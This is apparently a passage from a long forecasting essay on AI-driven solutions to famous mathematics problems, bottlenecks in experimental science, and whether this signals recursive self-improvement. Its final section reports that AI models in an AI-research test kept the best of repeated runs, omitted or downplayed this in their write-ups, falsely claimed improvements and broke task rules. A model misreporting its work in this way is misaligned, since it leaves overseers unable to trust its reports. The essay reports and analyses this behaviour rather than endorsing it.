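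| Multiple of the old rate | Before 2028 | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2% | 5% | 2143 |
| 10 | 6% | 17% | 38% | 2038 |
| 30 | 18% | 42% | 76% | 2030 |
| 100 | 48% | 84% | 99% | Early 2028 |
| 300 | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Spring 2027 |

The row for 100 is close to the market's price for 2028, but it also implies that a solution by 2035 is nearly certain. Few specialists would accept that, which is a reason to prefer the mixture for this problem.

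### Aaronson, Fortnow and the barriers

Two experts who have studied P versus NP for decades disagree about how close an answer is. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Eight days later, Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

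In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) discussed the proofs that VP and VNP differ, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released separately on 23 November. Computer scientists had considered that problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Aaronson still gave no date for a proof that P ≠ NP, and wondered whether it would come the next day or in a year. One day later, after the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, he changed his mind about the difficulty of proving any exponent above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

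Fortnow argues that a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and that nobody has a good way to begin. He compares using AI models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate to reach the moon. If he expects to live another 25 years, his view fits the old hazard rate, which gives an 86% chance of no proof in that time. He is in effect forecasting that AI will make little or no difference to this problem.

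A reader called Patrick replied on Computational Complexity that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people couldn't solve the problem in centuries. Patrick also pointed to the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. A proof once seemed hopeless because it had to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually found one.

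The recent AI results weaken Fortnow's argument in the same way, since the matrix and VP proofs also rule out every method of a certain kind. But those methods use only arithmetic operations such as addition and multiplication. P versus NP covers anything a computer can do with bits, so a hypothetical fast algorithm has many more ways to work. Success on the restricted versions is evidence, but it doesn't show that the full problem is within reach.

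Theorists have also proved that several families of techniques can't settle P versus NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counts three such barriers:

- **Relativization.** An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers one kind of question. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that would make P equal NP and another that would make them differ. An argument that works the same way with any oracle attached therefore can't settle the question.
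- **Natural proofs.** Many proofs that a task is hard look for an easily tested property that most functions have and easily computed ones lack. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that such a test could also break encryption, which depends on easily computed functions that look random. If strong encryption is possible, a proof of this kind is not.
- **Algebrization.** Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the first barrier to newer techniques that translate computations into polynomials.

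The barriers rule out only certain techniques, so a proof could still use a different one. According to Aaronson, both VP proofs seem to end with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something guaranteed to differ from every item on a list. He expects this to avoid the natural-proofs barrier, but he couldn't yet explain how the proofs overcome an algebraic version of the relativization barrier. Diagonalization alone usually can't overcome that barrier in P versus NP, so the new part of the argument, a kind of compression, would have to make the difference.

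Aaronson had also become less certain that P ≠ NP. He had put the chance at 97%, but lowered it to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some problems with easily checked solutions take exponentially long to solve. He raised it to 96% after the VP proofs. If he is right, any resolution will almost certainly be a proof that no fast algorithm exists, so a forecaster can't count on someone finding a fast algorithm by luck.

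A mixture can combine the two men's views. Suppose there is a 30% chance that P versus NP is within reach, which would make the hazard rate 100 times the old one, and a 70% chance that the old rate still applies. The chance of a resolution is then 15% before 2028, 27% before 2030 and 33% before 2035. If the chance that the problem is within reach is 10% instead, the chance of a resolution before 2028 falls to 5%, and if it is 60%, the chance rises to 29%. These inputs are judgements, but they cover a wide range of opinion.

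Anyone who thinks there is a 40% chance that Fortnow is right, and still accepts the market's 50%, must believe that a problem within reach has a hazard rate of about 160% a year, or a half-life of five months. That is hard to justify without inside information.

Each year without a proof should also lower the estimated chance that the problem is within reach. Someone who starts at 50%, and assumes a hazard rate of 59% a year if the problem is within reach, should lower that estimate to about 36% after one year and 23% after two.

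### The other Millennium problems

Three other Millennium problems remain, and one of them, the Yang–Mills problem, is half solved. Solving it requires proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a precise mathematical object and that it has a mass gap. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a Lean proof of the first part on 26 October. A committee of five chosen by OpenAI and chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross accepted the proof on 9 November but conceded that it didn't yet fully understand the proof. The mass gap is still open, and the Clay Mathematics Institute pays only for both parts together.

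*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement, describes a problem that a Lean check couldn't catch. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it.

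The Hodge conjecture is that certain geometric features of shapes defined by polynomial equations always come from simpler shapes of the same kind. Palazzolo's September 2026 article, *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, includes the conjecture among its keywords. But 陳 wrote on 29 November that OpenAI had only partial results on it and on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and that nobody had independently verified them.

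Forecasts for these three problems are much weaker than those for P versus NP. The Metaculus median for Yang–Mills, 2052, dates from before the existence proof. Specialists also misjudged which problem AI would solve after Navier–Stokes. A forecaster could treat each of the three as a mixture and give Yang–Mills a higher chance of being within reach. However, a proof that the theory exists may not contain the idea needed for the mass gap.

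Markets on the prizes are a poor guide to when a problem will be solved. In June 2026, prices on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035. The 13% was too high, because no known solution could meet the two-year rule in time. The market also excludes disproofs unless a question specifically allows them, so people could dispute whether a Navier–Stokes prize counts, since the proof is that smooth motion can break down.

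### Which evidence would improve an estimate?

**Partial results** can be a strong signal that a full solution is near. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked him, on the evening before the Riemann announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had proved six weeks earlier that the zeros lie in a strip around the line where the hypothesis places them.

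Most partial results are much weaker evidence that a problem will soon be solved, because they are so common. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some special cases solved. Even if every problem that AI was about to solve had such a result, finding one would only double the estimated chance that AI will soon solve the problem, since about half of the listed problems have one. The strip of zeros was different because it was the first result of its kind.

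False claims make it harder to measure progress on a problem, so a forecaster should count only partial results that somebody has checked. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt counted 12 or 13 papers mentioning the Hodge conjecture that appeared online in September and October 2025. He judged all but one to be nonsense, apparently written by AI.

**Spending** matters because a problem's yearly hazard rate depends on how much work goes into it that year. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) estimates that the work on Navier–Stokes cost at least $10 million including electricity, more than OpenAI's own figure. A public project on P versus NP is much smaller. According to Maier, about 20 hours after it began on 22 November, it had 117 agents at work, compared with about 10,000 for Navier–Stokes. They had produced 457 small results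 that passed a Lean check, but Maier saw no sign that an answer was closer. On its website, *Does P = NP?*, the project asks sponsors to pay for the computing and still lists the problem as unsolved.

Litt told Epoch AI that, for some problems, number theorists have predicted the year of a solution fairly accurately by working out how much computing a known method needs and when computers will be fast enough. One example is finding three cubes that add up to a given number. Nobody can do this for P versus NP, because nobody knows a method that would succeed with enough computing.

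**Ease of checking** affects how soon a problem is solved and how soon the solution is confirmed. AI agents can discard failed attempts quickly if a program can test them, and a forecast will resolve sooner if people can easily confirm that the proved theorem is the one the problem asks for. The committee needed its own tests for Yang–Mills because that problem, unlike P versus NP, has no short formal statement.

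**Success on similar problems** is the strongest argument for a high estimate on P versus NP. Between early October and 24 November 2026, AI settled the exponential time hypothesis, VP versus VNP, the matrix multiplication exponent and the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Its proof surprised specialists. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards it for years, complained in a message quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the paper used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he still expected the conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years.

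But these are four successes from an unknown number of attempts. OpenAI attempted P versus NP in September and has not announced a solution, though the attempt was too short to be strong evidence that the problem is out of reach.

Similarity by field is less reliable. In the same early-2026 interview, Litt said that AI models were "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem, appeared before the end of the year. A forecaster who gives the Hodge conjecture a low chance because AI was weak at algebraic geometry in early 2026 could likewise be too pessimistic.

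## Do the results in mathematics carry over to the experimental sciences?

The results in mathematics carry over only in part. AI has done best on experimental questions that resemble mathematics in two ways: laboratories had already collected the data, and answers could be scored quickly. Generating ideas faster saves much less time when every attempt needs a new experiment. AI agents have also struggled with questions for which nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

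### Cheap checks and repeated attempts

Checking a mathematical proof takes few resources, a failed attempt at one uses only computing time, and neither requires an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts this with biology, where progress depends on laboratory experiments that take time and money.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's ideas is right. It then needs about 3,000 ideas for a 95% chance that at least one is right. If a program can check an idea in a minute, 100 computers can check them all in half an hour. If each idea needs a two-week experiment and a laboratory can run 20 at a time, checking them all takes almost six years.

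Experiments also give false results. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right, and a test passes every right idea and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it will pass the right one and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the ideas that pass are right. Testing more ideas doesn't improve that share. The laboratory has to repeat the test or find a better one, which takes time. In mathematics, Lean almost never accepts a faulty proof, so a company can run thousands of agents on a conjecture and keep whatever passes.

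Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI's hypothesis without a good reason to expect a result. It finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with plenty of well-organised data, such as structural biology, rather than in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape of a single protein could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For about 50 years, researchers tried to calculate the shape from the order alone.

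A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction) has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give the teams only the order of the amino acids. Assessors then lay each predicted shape over the measured one. The standard score is the average of the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom). If those percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. Specialists regard a prediction that scores above about 90 as roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

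Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that the company's AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was still too inaccurate to be scientifically useful. The company rebuilt the system, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4. Kohli writes that it "essentially solved" the problem. Other scientists largely agreed, and in 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the rebuilding, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A forecaster who looked only at the 2018 system could easily have expected to wait much longer than two years.

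Kohli says the problem suited AI because it combined a huge number of possible shapes, a clear measure of success and decades of laboratory data to learn from. The data probably matters most to a forecaster. Laboratories had already done the slow work of measuring protein shapes, so DeepMind could test each new version of AlphaFold against known shapes without running an experiment. *Introductory Notes* (2026), from the same journal issue, points out that AlphaFold also avoided simulations that need a lot of computation by learning patterns from the data.

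CASP's question was only part of what biologists wanted to know. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished shape, but not how the chain folds into it. According to Kohli, how proteins change shape and what they do are still open questions. Whether protein folding counts as solved depends on which question the forecaster meant, as with Hilbert's problems.

In materials science, much of the slow laboratory work remains to be done. Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. The company estimated that this was equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress. But Kohli acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising ones. At ten a day, a laboratory would need more than a century to test all 380,000.

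### Designing proteins that bind

Designing a protein reverses the problem, because the researcher starts with a task and looks for a protein that can do it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the human body. For each target, at least one design attached. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) worked.

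The number of successes varied widely between targets, with 18 of the 35 coming from one target and only one from another. If the laboratory tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rates ranged from about 28% to less than 2%.

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but a specialised model chose the amino acids, and two others removed weak candidates before the laboratory made any proteins. The success rate would probably have been lower without this filtering. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target.

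Success rates were much higher when the model started from a protein that already worked. For example, 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments (66%) still attached to their targets.

A model can generate another thousand protein designs using only a computer, but researchers must make each protein in the laboratory and measure whether it attaches to its target. At OpenAI's success rate, they must test about nine designs to find one that attaches. A protein that attaches has passed only the first of many tests, unlike a Lean-checked proof of the right statement, which settles a conjecture. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins attach or whether they are toxic.

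### Two research questions without an answer key

Research questions can be difficult for AI even when experiments are fast. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research into AI itself, where experiments run on computers and often finish within hours. The questions were still difficult because no program can check whether a paper has answered them well.

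The team gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

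One paper scored 2 and the other scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering well. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistical problems. Their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors'. But the agents dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and one agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five hours.

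The agents could ask an AI reviewer for criticism. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and they stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers might one day provide some of the checking for open-ended research that Lean provides for proofs. However, this one reviewed only bad papers, so we can't tell from the study whether it would recognise a good one.

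Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. They had underestimated AI's technical ability, as most forecasters did in mathematics.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. But both models are older than the ones that solved the famous problems of autumn 2026, so this result could soon be out of date.

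### Copernicus was less accurate than Ptolemy

A correct theory can look worse than a wrong one for decades. Terence Tao explained how in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (March 2026). In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the planets move in circles around the Sun. His theory was simpler than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre, but its predictions were less accurate because astronomers had been refining Ptolemy's system for more than a thousand years. The Sun-centred theory became more accurate only in 1609, when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. Until then, a comparison of the two theories' predictions would have favoured the wrong one.

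A wrong theory can also pass its first tests. In the 18th century, Johann Bode promoted a simple rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, based on the six planets then known. Astronomers later discovered Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, and both fitted the rule. Neptune, discovered after them, was far from the distance the rule predicted, and Tao calls the rule a numerical fluke.

Tao argues that AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce, so the bottleneck is now working out which ones are right and worth pursuing. An AI might propose the correct explanation of dark matter next year along with thousands of wrong ones, and physicists might need decades to tell them apart. A forecasting question that required accepted evidence would stay open until they did.

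AI might have shortened the part of the 66 years that was spent waiting for an idea. Kepler relied on Tycho Brahe's measurements of the planets' positions, which were about ten times as precise as any before them. Brahe died in 1601, and Kepler published his finding that planets move in ellipses eight years later. With Brahe's data, an AI might have found the ellipses within days. But Brahe had needed decades to collect that data, and faster thinking would not have sped up his observations.

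### How much time do faster ideas save?

Drug development shows how much the slow stages matter. Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). Suppose researchers also need two years to find a promising idea and three years of laboratory work, in six rounds of six months each, before the trials. The last column of the table shows the case where better predictions reduce the six rounds to two.

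| Stage | Without AI | Ideas 1,000 times as fast | Faster ideas and fewer laboratory rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2 years | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Laboratory experiments | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Confirmation in clinical trials | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Total | 12.5 years | 10.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Time saved | | 16% | 32% |

If one stage takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Here *f* is 0.16 and *s* is 1,000, so the whole process becomes 1.19 times as fast. Even if generating ideas took no time, the result would still round to 1.19.

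Suppose a conjecture takes ten years of thought and one week of checking. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast and the checking still takes a week, the total falls to less than 11 days, which makes the whole process more than 340 times as fast.

In drug development, better ideas could save more time than faster ones. Suppose the first candidate fails after five years of trials, and a second one that is ready to start then succeeds. The total time rises from 12.5 to 17.5 years. An AI that picked the successful candidate at the start would save five years, compared with the two years saved by generating ideas instantly.

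An expert quoted by Murphy and colleagues expects many such bottlenecks to become visible only once AI speeds up everything around them. The expert compares them to the Suez Canal, where delays would cost far more if global shipping grew dramatically.

### Forecasts for science and medicine

LEAP's panel expected AI-discovered drugs to arrive slowly. In the survey of August and September 2025, the median expert thought these drugs would account for 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2040 was 45%, and the public's was 15%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more.

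Experts with low forecasts mostly cited the time that trials and approval take. Several also thought that the first AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in the earliest phase of trials but no better than other drugs in the next phase. Experts with high forecasts expected faster laboratory work and perhaps simulations that would shorten the trials.

The 2030 figure is also limited because the question counts only drugs found with AI methods that became available after 2022. A drug found at the start of 2023 that went straight into trials of average length would finish them in mid-2030. Progress in AI after 2025 could therefore do little to change the 2030 figure, but it could make a large difference by 2040.

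The same experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI by 2030, up from 3% in 2022. This share measures how widely scientists use AI, not how many open problems they solve with it.

Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the panel made forecasts for two scenarios, one with slow AI progress up to 2030 and one with rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' medians:

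| | 2023 | With slow AI progress | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected these diseases to kill half a million people a year more than two decades from now. Many panellists blamed poverty and weak health systems, which a new drug doesn't fix.

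The panel was far too cautious about the Millennium problems, so its medical forecasts could be too low as well. But a proof can appear within days of the first attempt, whereas a drug still has to go through years of trials. Large errors in the medical forecasts are therefore more likely for 2040 and later than for the next few years.

### Why experimental science could speed up too

Some scientists and AI companies expect the slow stages to get shorter as well. AlphaFold's predictions have already replaced some laboratory work. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins, and more than three million scientists have used it, according to Kohli. If AI could predict equally well how a drug affects the body, far fewer candidates would fail in trials. But biologists don't yet have data on drug effects as complete as the data on protein shapes that AlphaFold learned from.

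Automated laboratories could speed up the remaining experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described one in which GPT-5 proposed experiments, machines ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The system reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. This is good evidence that AI can run many rounds of routine experiments. But the goal was to improve a single number that machines could measure after each round, so the result is weaker evidence about research without a clear target.

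Some delays come from rules, which governments can change. Several LEAP panellists noted that regulators have approved drugs much faster in emergencies. Other delays are harder to avoid. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least that long, though researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign of success instead.

The strongest reason to expect fast solutions is that some questions may need no new experiments. In his interview with Tao, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that existing data could reveal far more than people have noticed. Tao agreed that scientists don't explore this enough. He gave the example of researchers who wanted to know how often scientists cite papers they haven't read, and who tracked how misprints in references spread from one paper to the next. The evidence had been in print for years, but nobody had thought to use it. If the answer to a famous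 scientific question is already in the data, AI could find it as quickly as it found some of the proofs of 2026.

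## What do solved problems say about the speed of AI progress?

The mathematical results of 2026 make it more likely that AI will soon do much of the work of AI research, but they are weak evidence about how fast progress would then become. Many people go further and argue that an AI able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will soon be able to improve AI itself. Each generation of AI would then help build a better one, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. This could make takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, both near and fast.

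The argument needs four premises:

- The ability behind the proofs also works on other tasks that have a definite test of success.
- AI research consists largely of such tasks.
- Faster thinking greatly speeds up AI research, even if the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before.
- Each improvement speeds up the next by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

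When an AI proves a famous conjecture, that is direct evidence only of its ability to prove such conjectures. Whether that ability is enough to speed up AI research depends on what AI research requires.

### Who named the Riemann hypothesis in advance?

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerous AI for three decades. In the same statement, which Zvi reprints, he compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nuclear weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%, so the stockpile would not be an immediate danger, but the same process might be able to enrich it further. The comparison is partly apt because enriching uranium to 15% takes most of the work of reaching 90%. But nobody can calculate how much work remains for AI, as physicists can for uranium.

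Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, gave the clearest warning in 2024, when he said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet" and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of people's problems. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this in his post on the proof.

Other examples fit Yudkowsky's description less well. Williams recalls one from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. This is a warning about giving an extremely powerful AI an open-ended goal, and doesn't imply that any AI able to prove the hypothesis would be that powerful.

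Häggström had also planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander about GPT-2, an early language model, but found that he had misremembered its example, which was P versus NP. People may now remember the Riemann hypothesis as the standard warning sign partly because AI has just helped to solve it.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving the Millennium problems would be "the time to panic". He was writing from memory, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He also complains that people keep choosing a new warning sign as soon as AI reaches the old one.

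So people did name famous open problems in advance, and at least one mathematician named this one, but the examples don't show that people singled it out from the others. They do help answer the objection that people chose the warning sign after the event. But a sign chosen in advance can still be a bad one. For example, many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with methods that turned out to be of little use for most other tasks.

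How much the proof should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the proof was if takeoff is near than if it isn't. Suppose someone had given a 20% chance of takeoff before 2030, or odds of 1 to 4. If a proof in 2026 was three times as likely given takeoff before 2030, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If it was only 1.5 times as likely, the chance rises to 27%. The lower figure is more reasonable for anyone who thinks the proof came from abilities specific to mathematics or depended heavily on Alpöge's guidance.

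### Does the ability extend beyond mathematics?

Yudkowsky's claim that the methods should extend to anything testable has a plausible mechanism. Companies train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that pass a test. This can work wherever a reliable test exists. Häggström points out that software engineering and cybersecurity have also seen tremendous advances over the past year. In both fields, a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked. He thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the skills that AI research needs, and that AI may be able to start recursive self-improvement within months.

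Ability in one of these fields doesn't translate exactly into ability in another. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into an index, with separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, slightly behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

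The difference is larger for everyday office work. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Williams suggests that AI may turn out to be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

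Even then, a takeoff could still be near, because AI only needs to be good at AI research for the feedback loop to start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't edit his videos. He expects AI with a narrow talent for research to produce more general AI later. His argument depends on whether AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at.

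### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

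The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was "very little evidence" that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He also thinks the limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a conjecture mostly for the theory people develop while working on it, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands why.

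Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many of the ideas were already known. If so, an AI that is very persistent and good at connecting published ideas might have found it sooner. The Riemann proof similarly combined Stepanov's 1969 method with theta lifts. But it is much easier to see in retrospect which ideas belonged together.

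Cindy Wu, who commented on Patel's essay, objects that before researchers can improve a score, they have to find one that measures what they want and that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text that was not in its training data, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that a real advance tends to improve results on many measures at once. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

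Wu also pointed out that much AI progress comes from better training data, which takes work to produce. Patel had helped fund a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers already do without being experts in other fields. This supports Patel's view that AI could take over the work. But the study covered only public datasets and the first stage of training, so it doesn't show how much companies need outside experts in the later stages.

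### Can conjectures help to forecast AI research?

AI Impacts had linked mathematical conjectures to AI progress years earlier. Bergal suggested that if open theoretical problems in AI are similar to problems in mathematics, the time people take to solve conjectures could provide a starting estimate of how long the AI problems will take. She didn't claim that the two kinds of problem are similar.

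Suppose advanced AI required solving three such problems, one after another. At the old hazard rate of 0.59% a year, each would take 169 years on average, and all three about 500 years. A forecaster who made this assumption and used this rate in 2020 would have concluded that advanced AI was very far away.

The same method gives a very different answer with data from 2026. The best-fitting rate, about 40% a year, would bring the average for all three down to about seven years. But any yearly chance from 4% to 78% fits the two Millennium solutions, and that range gives anything from two years to more than 70.

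More importantly, progress in AI may not depend on solving such problems at all. Patel argues that the advances of the past 15 years needed little new theory. The most useful questions in AI research, such as how to make a model learn from fewer examples, are often loosely worded and have no single answer. Conjecture data may help with a precise question about what a learning algorithm can do, but it is a poor guide to when takeoff will happen.

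### Could AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do original AI research. In October 2026 it published early results from InnovationEval in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). InnovationEval measures whether an AI can invent a training method as good as one that people have recently published. The AI has to do the whole project, from thinking of an idea to running the experiments and interpreting the results.

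The human-designed method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to beat a strong existing method without internet access, using at most 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour).

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared methods at similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

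Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models had trouble making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be almost two points too high on average. Their reasoning records show that both models knew keeping the best scores would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Unlike a Lean check, this kind of test can make a useless method look like a discovery if a model repeats it often enough.

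While Epoch AI was preparing the results, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched its starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several bad results. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as finding one.

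The test is good evidence that the models of summer 2026 could not replace a team of AI researchers, but it has three weaknesses as a guide to what comes next:

- It used only one human method, and that method was a success. Researchers also try many ideas that fail and never become papers, so SDPO is a higher standard than the result of an average research project.
- The two models that had not seen the paper were already behind the best ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had also done worse than Astra on Bloom's difficult Erdős problems.
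- The newer models knew the answer, so the test couldn't measure whether they would have invented it.

Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

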